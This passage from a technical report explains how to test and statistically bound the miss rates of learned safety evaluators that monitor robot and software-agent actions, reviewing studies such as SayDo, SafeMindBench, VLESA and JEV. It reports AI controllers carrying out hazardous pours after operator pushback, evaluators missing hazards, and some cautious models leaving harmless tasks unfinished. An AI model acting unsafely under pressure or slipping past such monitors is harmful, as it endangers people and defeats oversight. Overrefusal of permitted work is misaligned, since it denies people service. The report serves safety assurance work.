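A bound that holds when the mix of hazards changes has to use the miss rate for the hazard type the grader misses most often, because all the remaining hazardous runs might be of that type. If the grader misses 60% of unlabelled-container runs and less of everything else, the bound for 10,000 runs is 7.5 in 10,000. If it misses every unlabelled-container run, no number of runs gives a bound. The target for a grader is therefore a maximum miss rate for each hazard type, and a type that nobody has thought of has no maximum. Topan and colleagues ask for a similar check on vehicles, where the overall failure rate can meet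 its target while the failures fall on one group. Their example, from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, is a car that is safer than human drivers overall but tends to hit pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

False alarms can also obscure how often a robot acts hazardously. Suppose that the grader's false-alarm rate is 1% and that the robot acts hazardously in 1 run in 1,000. Among 10,000 runs, the grader flags about 100 safe ones and, with a 10% miss rate, nine of the ten hazardous ones. A perfectly safe robot would also produce about 100 flags, give or take ten by chance, so a total of 109 doesn't show that the robot is hazardous. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help, because if the false-alarm rate were really 1.1%, it would add ten flags, as many as there are hazardous runs.

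People therefore have to review the flagged runs. Topan and colleagues describe this arrangement for vehicles. Developers tune the automated analysers to catch as many failures as possible, and reviewers separate the real failures from the false alarms. Here the reviewers look at 109 runs instead of 10,000 and confirm nine as hazardous. If the 10% miss rate holds for every type, nine confirmed runs give an estimate of 1 in 1,000 and a 95% upper bound of about 1.7 in 1,000. At the upper bound, D would be 0.035 an hour, and the runtime evaluator's limit for SIL 2 would tighten from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

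## Testing the miss rate on labelled action traces

To show that an evaluator stays within its permitted miss rate, a team runs it on hazardous traces, counts the misses and calculates how high the true rate could still be. Engineers call this statistical testing. According to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022), statistical testing directly estimates a program's probability of failure on demand, with a confidence bound, and IEC 61508 recommends it.

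An evaluator's misses are systematic failures, but they can still have a probability, because nobody knows which scene the robot will meet next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models demands as arriving at random according to an operating profile (the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use), and the system fails on a randomly drawn demand with some probability. A test can estimate that probability only if it draws its traces from the same profile.

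### Freezing the evaluator

The team first fixes everything that can change a verdict: the model version, the prompt, the number and resolution of the images, the time limit, the threshold and the decoding settings, which control how random the model's word choice is. If a supplier hosts the model, the team needs a dated version, because the supplier may replace the model without changing its name. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar test for a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's next manoeuvre. The paper's ideal log records the software version and configuration with every verdict.

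Teams will be most tempted to adjust the threshold. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, studied software that estimates customers' ages at self-service tills. They set the threshold after the test, just high enough to catch every under-age person in it, and warned that doing so can make the software look more reliable than it is. A single outlier can also shift the threshold a lot. In one simulation with 600 under-age subjects, one bad estimate pushed it up to 26.9 years, and only 71% of adults got through without a manual check. An evaluator's developers should choose the threshold on one set of traces and test it on traces they haven't used.

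### Choosing what to count

A team could measure the miss rate per decision, per episode or per hazard. A decision is one verdict on one proposed action. An episode is a whole attempt at a task, including repeated verdicts and replanning. A hazard is one distinct hazardous scene, however often the robot runs through it. The laboratory robot's miss rate is measured per episode, like its demand rate, and an episode counts as a miss if the evaluator would have allowed the hazardous pour at any point.

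Unclear units can make a published result impossible to use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic language model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but nobody can calculate it because the card doesn't include the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

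The miss rate should be calculated over hazardous traces only, because a safe trace contains no hazard to miss. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the paper used the wrong denominator when testing an automatic checker for AI agents' work. It divided by all 271 test cases, although only 209 were defective, and claimed an error bound of 1.4% where the data supported 1.8%. The same mistake would understate the bound far more for a robot whose hazards are rare. If 100 of 10,000 traces are hazardous and the evaluator misses none, the test supports a miss rate below about 3%, but dividing by all 10,000 would give 0.03%.

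### Drawing and labelling the traces

The team then sets up scenes in the proportions it expects in use, lets the current controller plan, and keeps the traces in which the controller proposes the hazardous action. If it does so in half of the hazardous scenes, 600 such scenes yield about 300 traces. Hand-written bad plans are quicker to produce, but many will show obvious dangers that the controller already avoids.

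Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why the proportions in a test set matter, using an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both testers worked correctly, but neither figure is right for Germany, where the ratio of cats to dogs is about four to three and the accuracy would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore objects to the common practice of testing each combination of features about equally often.

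Kaur gives a more extreme case, in which all of a system's failures occur in one kind of situation that is almost absent from the test but very common in use. A perfect test result then puts no limit on the failure rate in use. A team has to argue separately that its traces resemble the robot's work, however large the test is.

People next decide whether the action in each scene was hazardous, without seeing the evaluator's verdict. An annotator who has just read that "the bucket appears to contain water" will look less carefully for acid. Salako and Muhammad also require the rule for deciding the correct answer to be fixed in advance and independently of the monitor's score. Alt checked the language model that had judged answers in the SayDo study by labelling a random 50 of its 12,658 verdicts, without knowing the verdict or which model had written the answer. He agreed with all 33 of the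 "safe" verdicts on hazardous or safe-alternative tasks in that sample. By the calculation below, up to 8.7% of such verdicts could still be wrong.

### How many hazardous traces a claim needs

If the true miss rate is p and the traces are independent, the evaluator gets through n hazardous traces without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants n to be large enough that an evaluator with an unacceptable miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of such a run. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

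n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is roughly 3/p, which is the rule of three again.

When the evaluator misses x traces out of n, the exact upper bound is the miss rate at which x or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on language models as graders, gives this bound as a quantile of the beta distribution, which is easy to compute. The spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x). The table shows how many hazardous traces the team needs for each result.

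| Miss rate to be shown (95% confidence) | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 1 for the laboratory robot) | 5,990 | 9,486 | 12,590 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (SIL 2 for the laboratory robot) | 59,914 | 94,876 | 125,914 |

A single miss increases the number of traces required by more than half, and two misses roughly double it. A test on 2,995 traces supports a claimed miss rate of 0.1% with no misses, 0.16% with one and 0.21% with two.

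The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the limit, and it does not mean that the next audit will find no errors. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes both points about a bound of the same kind.

At one demand every 50 hours, a single robot would have to work continuously for 34 years to meet 5,990 hazards and for 342 years to meet 59,914. He and colleagues call this the curse of rarity, because nearly all data from normal operation contain little information about the events that matter. A team therefore has to stage or simulate most of its hazardous traces.

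### Planning for a miss

A good evaluator can easily fail a test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is half the limit, it passes only 22% of the time, and if the rate is a tenth of the limit, it passes 74% of the time. Allowing up to two misses, with the larger sample this requires, raises those chances to 39% and 97%. The developers should therefore aim for a miss rate well below the limit and decide how many misses to allow before they start the test.

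Testers can't choose the number of traces as they go along. Suppose a team plans 299 traces, sees a miss, extends the test to 473, sees another and extends it to 628, applying the correct row of the table at each stage. An evaluator with a true miss rate of exactly 1% should pass 5% of the time, but here it passes about 9% of the time because it gets up to three attempts. *Two Conformal Constructions* points out that a test whose length depends on its results needs a sequential procedure, which spreads the permitted 5% over all the looks at the data.

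The developers will also want to fix whatever caused the miss. The fix produces a new version of the evaluator, and the earlier traces can't count as fresh evidence for it because the developers have now worked with them. They can still use the missed trace to check that the fault has not returned.

Salako and Muhammad analyse a miss differently, using Bayesian statistics, which combine the test results with an assessor's prior beliefs. They look for the most sceptical beliefs consistent with the assessor's stated evidence, and ask how many further error-free verdicts would restore 95% confidence after one failure. The answer depends heavily on those beliefs. No finite number is enough in one case, where the assessor has set a minimum for the total error rate but not for misses and false alarms separately. A sceptic may then assume that a sufficiently reliable monitor practically never makes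 the type of error that has just occurred, so the error counts as proof that the monitor isn't reliable enough. An assessor who can justify a small minimum for each type of error gets a finite answer. The case without a finite answer is extreme, but it is a reason to record misses and false alarms separately from the start.

### Why variants of one scene count for less

The formula assumes independent traces. A team that needs 3,000 will probably build 120 scenes and vary each one 25 times, with different lighting, bottle positions and wording. The results for the 25 variants of a scene will mostly agree, so the traces will not be independent.

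The correlation ρ between results from the same group measures this similarity. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of traces by 1 + (m − 1)ρ for groups of m. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 traces contain about as much information as 880 independent ones. The correction comes from a formula for variances and is only a rough guide for rare events. Kaur advises against using the reduced number in the exact bound and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial. For 120 groups of 25 with ρ = 0.1 and no misses, that model gives an upper bound of 0.20%, twice the bound for independent traces.

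The within-scene correlation ρ is hard to estimate because a test without misses gives no information about whether misses cluster. The value has to come from other data, perhaps from tests of an earlier, worse version of the evaluator. The cautious alternative is to count each scene once, as a miss if the evaluator misses any of its variants. The result then holds for any value of ρ, but 120 scenes without a miss support only a claim that the miss rate is below 2.5%.

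Alt took this cautious view in SayDo, basing the main comparisons on its eleven tasks rather than its 11,480 episodes. The tasks have fixed object positions, so repeated runs differ only in the randomness of the model's output. An evaluator that made no mistakes on eleven independent tasks would have shown that its miss rate is below about 24%.

Scenes can be related too, for instance if one engineer wrote them all or one image generator drew them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds for assessors who are unsure their tests are independent. The assessors state how confident they are in independence and in positive or negative correlation, and the method finds the least favourable case consistent with those statements. The method still requires judgement, but the assessors' assumptions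 are written down, so others can dispute them.

### The limit set by the labels

Annotators also make mistakes, and their error rate limits how low a miss rate the test can demonstrate, however many traces it uses. Suppose they mark 3,000 traces as hazardous, but 30 of them (1%) are harmless. A perfect evaluator would judge those 30 "safe", and the test would count them as misses, giving an upper bound of about 1.4% on the miss rate. Even this evaluator could not demonstrate a miss rate of 0.1% on these labels.

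The opposite mistake, marking a hazardous trace as safe, is more dangerous. Suppose that annotators do this to 1% of the hazardous traces, which removes them from the test. If the evaluator misses exactly those traces, perhaps because the acid is hard for both people and models to see, its true miss rate is 1% but the test finds no misses.

Adjudication, in which further experts re-examine doubtful cases, removes harmless traces from the count of misses. The team only has to review the thirty traces on which the evaluator and the annotators disagree. But if it reviews only apparent misses, the count can't rise, and a lenient panel will lower it too far. It is better to mix in traces that the evaluator caught and to hide the verdicts again.

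Adjudicating disagreements doesn't catch hazards that everyone overlooked, because the annotators and the evaluator agree on those traces. More annotators help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two people each err on 1% of traces, independently, both will be wrong on 1 in 10,000, which is still twice the SIL 2 limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵. In practice the rate will tend to be higher, because people often err on the same difficult scenes. For targets this low, the team has to know the hazard is there without relying on somebody to notice it. It can put the acid in the bucket itself or measure the contents, which takes seconds with a strip of pH paper.

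Some disagreements come from a missing definition rather than a mistake. Two chemists may differ on whether a trace of bleach in a rinsed bottle is a hazard, and neither a third chemist nor a measurement will resolve that until the team has defined how much bleach counts as a hazard.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues observe that a permitted percentage of failures often hides this problem, because readers can't tell whether it represents an accepted weakness of the classifier or an allowance for bad test samples. They prefer to clean the test set thoroughly and then permit no failures. That advice suits a team with a few hundred traces, but with 60,000, some faulty labels will survive any cleaning, so the team needs to set a rule for them before it sees the results.

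### People, simulators and real outcomes

People can judge hazards that nobody listed in advance, and for many scenes they are the only available source of labels, but they are slow. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) built software for testing language models on physical robots and ran 20 trials per task. People assess the record of each trial in a web page. An evaluator that made no mistakes in 20 independent trials would have shown a miss rate below about 14%.

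A simulator can label traces automatically because it contains the true state of the scene. In SayDo, each simulated liquid has a tag for the substance it represents, and pouring transfers the tag to the receiving vessel. A short program written for each task then checks whether the simulated world was ever in an unsafe state. The program makes no mistakes from fatigue, and it detects acid whether or not the bucket is labelled. But it covers only the hazards that someone has programmed, and an error in it affects every trace of that task in the same way.

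Real outcomes are often ambiguous, though they seem to be the best evidence. Salako and Muhammad distinguish two cases. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre and nothing else intervenes, what happens next shows whether the monitor was right. If the monitor intervenes, it changes the outcome, and a safe stop doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, which requires a model of the other road users. Salako and Muhammad leave the uncertainty in such labels out of their calculation.

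Even when the evaluator allows the pour, the outcome may not show whether it was hazardous. The robot may mix bleach and acid under a working fume hood without hurting anyone, but the pour was still hazardous. A physical test should therefore measure whether the hazardous condition was present rather than whether anyone was hurt. The test can use coloured water in marked containers, provided that the evaluator's cameras and task log show what they would show with the real chemicals.

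### Getting by with fewer physical traces

Simulation can supply large numbers of test scenes, but using them to estimate the miss rate assumes that the evaluator misses simulated hazards as often as real ones. This assumption may fail if rendered liquids look cleaner than real ones or simulated task logs have no gaps. The team can check it by building some scenes in both forms and comparing the verdicts, but the number of physical scenes will again be small. If the evaluator misses no hazards in 299 physical scenes, the results support an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, and any lower figure depends on the simulated results.

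Stratified testing divides the hazardous traces into classes and tests each one separately. Suppose that 5% of hazardous pours involve an unlabelled container. A team would need to draw about 6,000 hazardous traces from the operating profile to obtain 299 of this kind, but it could build those 299 directly. To combine the classes into one miss rate, the team weights each result by the class's share in use. If it doesn't know the shares, it has to use the bound for the worst class, as with a test grader. Wiesbrock would refine the classes until the failure rate is about equal throughout each one, but concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources.

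Bounds that are claimed together have to share the permitted chance of error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes the simplest method, which is to divide it among them. With five classes, each bound gets a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, so claiming a miss rate of at most 1% for each class takes 459 traces per class without a miss, or 2,295 in total.

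Importance sampling also tests likely failures more often than they occur, and then gives each result a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. Here is a small example with 1,000 traces, half of them with unlabelled containers:

| Container | Share in use | Traces tested | Weight | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 5% | 500 | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
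| Labelled | 95% | 500 | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

The raw miss rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and the reweighted estimate is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. One miss among the labelled containers would have added 1.9 weighted misses and nearly doubled the estimate, so most of the uncertainty comes from the traces that the team chose to test less often.

The exact binomial bound no longer applies, because weighted misses aren't simple counts. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement for simulated control systems:

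upper bound = Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

Z is the reweighted estimate, V the variance of the weighted results, N the number of traces, W the largest possible weight, and β the permitted chance of error. To keep W small, Dietrich and colleagues always draw a share of the tests from the ordinary profile. In the example above, drawing 53% of the tests from the profile and 47% from unlabelled containers alone would give the half-and-half mixture, with W equal to 1/0.53, or about 1.9.

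With β at 5%, the three terms for the example are 0.2%, 0.12% and 1.64%, so the upper bound is about 2%. A thousand traces drawn from the ordinary profile would have contained about two misses and given an exact bound of 0.63%. Targeted sampling found ten times as many misses, which helps the developers, but it supports a weaker claim because of the last term. Even with no misses, that term leaves a bound of about 16/N, compared with 3/N for the ordinary test.

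The advantage appears only in very large tests. With a million traces and the same miss rates, the weighted bound would be 0.205% and the ordinary one 0.208%. Dietrich and colleagues' results fit this. For a simulated quadcopter with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without it. The gain was clearer for a car's adaptive cruise control, where the failures were clustered at the edge of the range of conditions assumed to be safe. A team can label a million traces only with a program, so for this purpose the method is suited to simulation.

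Calculating the weights also requires the probability of each trace occurring in use. A team can estimate that for a few named features, such as whether a container has a label, but hardly for a whole camera image. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, the assurance company that took part in the research, similarly makes the guarantee conditional on a faithful enough simulator and an appropriate assumed operating profile. If unlabelled containers make up 10% of hazardous pours instead of 5%, the miss rate in the example is 0.4%, and the 1,000 verdicts would not reveal the error.

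## Error rates measured in current evaluators

To meet SIL 1, the laboratory robot's evaluator may miss at most 1 hazardous action in 2,000. Testing whether a current model comes near that rate requires running it on hazardous cases and comparing its verdicts with the truth. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested learned judges, but they measured different things, and only some of the results are miss rates.

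### How often current controllers act unsafely

Alt's SayDo study, published in November 2026, tests robot controllers and uses a judge only to score some of the results. Its eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a kitchen, each combine a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the robot has to tip "today's leftovers" into a waste beaker, but one leftover is bleach and the beaker holds acid washes. In another, someone asks the robot to light a candle a few centimetres below a cotton curtain. The clue to the hazard is always in the controller's input, for example in a bottle's tracking record, and never in the instruction.

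Six vision-language models attempted every task in six settings. The simplest was a chat question about what an imagined robot should do. In the most realistic, the model controlled a simulated arm, saw camera images and issued one command at a time. The settings in between introduced images, written plans and step-by-step control. Whenever a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without giving new information about the hazard. Each task also had a harmless version, and ten had a version with a safe way to do the job. Ten runs of each combination gave 11,480 episodes, after excluding 40 runs in which the hazard never arose.

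Averaged over the models, the unsafe-action rate rose from 14% in chat to 47% on the simulated arm. The difference is 33 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 43. The average covers two very different groups:

| Model | Chat about an imagined robot | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 23% |
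| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% |

The entire increase comes from the first three models, whose weights are public. The two GPT models were safe partly because they were cautious. On the simulated arm, they left 15% and 25% of the harmless tasks unfinished, compared with 5% to 11% for the other four models.

GPT-6 Astra, the safest controller in the study, did nothing unsafe in 100 simulator runs, but those runs cover only ten tasks. With ten independent tasks, the upper bound on its chance of acting unsafely is 26%. At 0.04 hazardous scenes an hour, the demand rate on its evaluator could still be 0.01 an hour. That is half the value used so far for the laboratory robot, so it justifies only about doubling the permitted miss rate.

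The rate also varies between scenes that a hazard list would treat as the same. Two of the laboratory tasks involve mixing bleach with acid. On the simulated arm, the models did so in 19 of 60 runs when preparing a buffer solution and in 3 of 60 when clearing away leftovers. A designer who used the second figure for a robot that mostly prepares solutions would underestimate the demand rate by a factor of about six.

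Pushback came before 217 of the 547 unsafe episodes in which a model controlled the arm step by step on a hazardous task. In most of these, a single reassurance from the operator, such as "the fridge is fine", was enough. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each pour or placement against the laboratory's records. If the monitor is a learned evaluator, its designer should consider leaving the operator's remarks out of the trace, since they could sway the evaluator as they swayed the controller.

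### What 33 correct "safe" verdicts prove

In SayDo, only the written answers and plans needed a judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, judged them against a rubric based on the task's specification. This task is easier than a runtime evaluator's because the rubric identifies the safety rule at stake.

Alt checked 50 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the judge on 48 (96%, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%). In both disagreements, the judge called an answer to the candle task unsafe and Alt did not. He confirmed all 33 "safe" verdicts on the hazardous tasks and their safe-alternative versions, which gives an upper bound of 8.7% on the share of such verdicts that are wrong.

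This is a bound on the false omission rate. Estimating a miss rate requires a count of hazardous answers, and the sample contained hardly any. The judge called three of the 50 answers unsafe. Two of those were the false alarms, and the third was really unsafe. One success in one attempt shows only that the miss rate is below 95%.

Suppose 3,600 answers divide in the same proportions as the sample, with 3,300 judged safe, 100 correctly judged unsafe and 200 false alarms. If 8.7% of the "safe" verdicts were wrong, the judge would have missed 287 hazardous answers and caught 100, a miss rate of 74%. The validation can't rule out a miss rate that high.

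The false omission rate suits Alt's purpose, because the judge serves as a test grader, but it is an inefficient way to find a miss rate. If one answer in ten is hazardous, a miss rate of 1% corresponds to a false omission rate of about 0.11%. Demonstrating that rate would require labelling about 2,700 "safe" verdicts without finding an error. If the answers were already known to be hazardous, 299 without an error would be enough.

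SayDo does contain such a collection, although Alt did not use it to test a judge. The simulator recorded 845 unsafe episodes in which a model controlled the arm step by step, and the data are public. A team could cut each record just before the hazardous command and give the earlier part to its evaluator. If the episodes were independent, catching all 845 would support an upper bound of 0.35% on the miss rate. But they come from only eleven tasks, so the cautious bound is about 24%. The collection is therefore better for finding weaknesses in an evaluator than for certifying one.

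### A benchmark judge without a human check

*SafeMind* (2025) introduced SafeMindBench, a set of 5,558 samples that test whether a robot's planning model avoids hazards. A judge based on GPT-4 receives the planned actions, a text description of the scene and a criterion such as "Don't place the egg in the microwave", and answers "Safe" or "Unsafe". Its prompt restricts it to the given criterion, so a plan that keeps the egg out of the microwave but puts a towel on the hob would pass.

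Human reviewers checked the tasks and the images, but the paper reports no comparison between the judge's verdicts and human labels. It therefore gives no upper bound below 100% on the judge's miss rate.

The benchmark's comparisons between systems may still be sound. The paper's own SafeMindAgent had the highest safety rate, at 71.9%. The best competitor, ReAct, an agent design that alternates reasoning with actions, reached 47.4%. If the two were equally safe, the judge would have to have missed 47% of SafeMindAgent's unsafe plans and none of ReAct's. A difference that large is unlikely, so SafeMindAgent is probably safer.

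The 71.9% figure is less certain. If the judge missed 30% of SafeMindAgent's unsafe plans, the true unsafe rate would be 40% instead of 28%. There is also reason to expect more misses on this system than on the others. SafeMindAgent runs on GPT-4o, which is closely related to the judge, and its last module checks each list of actions against safety rules before releasing it. The unsafe plans that reach the judge have therefore already passed a similar check, as happens when developers repair everything their grader flags.

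### A filter trained on generated hazards

*VLESA* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured a miss rate directly, although its system evaluates people's actions instead of robots'. A safety filter receives a frame of first-person video, the person's presumed goal and a sentence describing the next action, and classifies the action as safe or unsafe. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions, a two-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for this task missed 10.6% of the unsafe actions and flagged 9.8% of the safe ones. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that was prompted but not fine-tuned for the task, missed 64.9% of the unsafe actions and flagged 5.0% of the safe ones.

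Llama 4 Scout wrote the unsafe actions by altering safe actions from real footage so that they broke one of 32 rules. The same model later failed to recognise almost two thirds of them. Perhaps it can write hazards that it can't detect, or perhaps many of the altered actions were harmless. Some of the rules suggest the latter, because they forbid wasting resources or putting the wrong items in a compost bin. The automatic checks that Hu and colleagues describe cover the vocabulary of the altered actions, not whether they are dangerous. The trained filter may have learned to detect altered sentences as well as danger. The 10.6% is therefore a miss rate for actions that Llama 4 Scout wrote to be unsafe, which may differ from the miss rate for actions that injure people.

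The second test uses 189 computer-generated videos of developing accidents, in which human raters marked the moment to intervene. The system predicts several possible next actions and intervenes if the filter classifies any of them as unsafe. With five predictions, it intervened within half a second of the marked moment in 187 of the 189 videos (98.9%). The two misses give an upper bound of 3.3% on the miss rate.

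All of these videos contain danger, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a system that always raised the alarm would have scored 100%. Checking five predictions also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If each prediction had an independent 9.8% chance of causing one, the system would intervene needlessly at about 40% of safe moments. The errors are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but the laboratory robot can tolerate only 0.6%. With a single prediction, the system intervened in time in only 72% of the videos.

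### Counts from software agents

The most detailed counts come from a study of software agents, not robots. These agents are programs that use a language model to read files, call tools and send messages. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) compared five judges on 5,219 records of such agents. The hazards include leaking passwords and following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Four judges are language models that explain their verdicts, while the fifth, JEV, returns only scores and probabilities. Each judge gives a risk score from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as "hazardous".

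The published counts allow a calculation of both error rates. JEV had the best average score of the five on the paper's main measure, and the language model GLM-5.2 came second:

| Collection | JEV: hazards missed | JEV: false alarms | GLM-5.2: hazards missed | GLM-5.2: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench500 | 2 of 243 (0.8%) | 12% | 41 of 181 (23%) | 2.1% |
| R-Judge | 45 of 295 (15%) | 7.5% | 34 of 289 (12%) | 0.8% |
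| MCPHunt | 238 of 769 (31%) | 17% | 496 of 721 (69%) | 2.1% |
| TraceSafe | 94 of 260 (36%) | 25% | 88 of 218 (40%) | 4.2% |

JEV's two misses in 243 give an upper bound of 2.6% on its miss rate, the lowest that any of the studies supports. Its false-alarm rate was 12%, which would cause more than two needless stops an hour on the laboratory robot.

The ATBench500 result is also the best of twenty, from five judges on four collections, and picking the best result after seeing them all tends to favor a lucky one. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among all twenty raises the bound to 4.1%. Chance can't explain the rest of the table, though. JEV missed 36% of the hazards in TraceSafe with the same threshold, so a buyer who knew only the ATBench500 result would be badly misled about that kind of trace.

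Some of the misses in TraceSafe and MCPHunt may be disagreements about what counts as unsafe behaviour, because Wang and Gao revised the labels for both collections, mainly to separate attacks that the agent resisted from those it followed. They suggest that future studies use independently reviewed labels.

The counts above include only traces for which the judge returned a valid verdict. JEV returned no valid verdict for seven of the 250 hazardous traces in ATBench500. If the robot continues without a verdict, those seven also count as misses, and the total of nine in 250 gives a bound of 6.2%. If the robot stops when a verdict is missing, the bound is 2.5%.

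Accuracy can make a judge look much more reliable than it is when traces without a valid verdict are left out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was correct on 98.7% of the ATBench500 traces that it judged, but it returned valid verdicts for only 135 of the 250 safe traces and 16 of the 250 hazardous ones. A robot that proceeded whenever the judge gave no valid verdict would have carried out 236 of the 250 hazardous actions, including the two that the judge wrongly passed.

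Alt had a related problem when he used a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to classify the reasoning of the controllers in SayDo. It returned no label for 1,779 records, all but eight of them because the provider's content filter had blocked the request. Content filters are meant to keep people from getting dangerous information, and a question about bleach and acid can look like an attempt to do so. A team that uses a hosted model as an evaluator should test how often the provider blocks its hazardous traces. The fail-safe rule turns blocked requests into stops, but if the filter also blocks harmless chemistry, those stops use up the budget for false alarms.

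The judges also differ in speed. JEV's median response time was 0.99 seconds, and 95% of its verdicts took 2.02 seconds or less. The language models had medians between 8 and 36 seconds. The laboratory robot's evaluator has 5.4 seconds to respond if the arm doesn't wait, so most of the language models' verdicts would come too late unless the robot paused at a hold point. The measured times exclude failed attempts and retries, so delays in use could be longer.

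### Equal totals, different verdicts

Failure-First, a self-published research project on attacks against AI systems, has tested some of its own automatic graders. The results are weak evidence about current evaluators, because the samples are small and the graders have fewer than two billion parameters. One grader flagged 12 of 39 benign traces, a false-alarm rate of 31% with a 95% interval from 19% to 46%. In separate checks on 20 traces each, that grader was right about 70% of the time and another 15%.

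The better of the two also evaluated 80 traces in which an attacker had tried to obtain dangerous robot actions, and it called 56% of them safe. Failure-First takes this as evidence that such small models cannot judge robot actions. That may well be true, but the figure alone doesn't show it, because some of the attacks may have failed and the project reports no human labels for these traces. Any number of the "safe" verdicts, from none to all, could be correct.

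In 58 traces from models that generate robot actions, both graders found that 42 of the attacks (72.4%) had succeeded. But they gave the same verdict on just 32% of the traces, so their matching totals don't show that they agree on individual traces.

Part of that disagreement is about the degree of success. The graders agreed on only 32% of traces, but they used a scale that treats full and partial success as different verdicts and counts both towards the success total. They must have agreed more often on whether an attack succeeded at all. Each grader chose "failed" 16 times, so they could disagree on that question for at most 32 traces and must have agreed on at least 26, or 45%. However, two graders that each said "succeeded" at random 72.4% of the time would agree on about 60% of the traces, so agreement has to be well above that level before it means much.

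A grader can estimate the unsafe rate correctly and still miss every hazard. This would happen if a robot acted hazardously in 100 of 10,000 runs and the grader flagged 100 harmless runs instead. A developer therefore can't establish the miss rate by showing that the grader and the human reviewers found the same unsafe rate. To measure it, the developer has to compare their verdicts trace by trace and count the hazardous traces that the grader passed.

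### The measured bounds beside the targets

Part of the gap between the published results and the SIL 1 limit of 0.05% comes from the small size of the tests. The largest set of hazardous traces in Wang and Gao's comparison has 797. If a judge caught every one, the test would show only that its miss rate was below 0.38%, a bound more than seven times the limit.

Larger tests would not show that the judges in these studies meet SIL 1, because the judges miss too many hazards. If JEV's true miss rate on ATBench500 were 0.05%, fewer than one test in a hundred would produce two or more misses in 243. Even the best result is therefore evidence against meeting SIL 1. A judge trained on one laboratory's hazards might do better than these general ones, but its developers would have to show this with their own hazardous traces.

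For each study, the table gives the tightest bound on the miss rate that the results support at 95% confidence, assuming the cases are independent. The studies used different hazards and labels, so the order of the rows does not rank the evaluators.

| Evaluator and test | Hazardous cases missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Multiple of the SIL 1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV on software agents, best collection (Wang and Gao) | 2 of 243 | 2.6% | about 50 |
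| Video monitor with five predictions, false alarms unmeasured (Hu and colleagues) | 2 of 189 | 3.3% | about 65 |
| The monitor's filter alone, on generated hazards (Hu and colleagues) | 10.6% | above 10.6% | over 200 |
| SayDo's judge of written answers (Alt) | 0 of 1 | 95% | 1,900 |
| SafeMindBench's judge (*SafeMind*) | no human labels | 100% | 2,000 |
| Small graders of attack traces (Failure-First) | no count of misses | 100% | 2,000 |
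| *Laboratory robot, SIL 1* | *0 of 5,990 needed* | *0.05%* | *1* |
| *Laboratory robot, SIL 2* | *0 of 59,914 needed* | *0.005%* | *0.1* |

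## Why a learned evaluator has no fixed failure rate

Relays of one make fail at a fairly steady rate for most of their useful life, so the manufacturer can print that rate on a data sheet. A learned evaluator with frozen settings doesn't wear out, so it will pass and catch the same hazardous traces next year as it does today. Its miss rate is the probability that the next hazardous trace is one it passes. That probability is defined only for a given operating profile, because the workplace, the people giving instructions and the robot's controller determine which traces come next.

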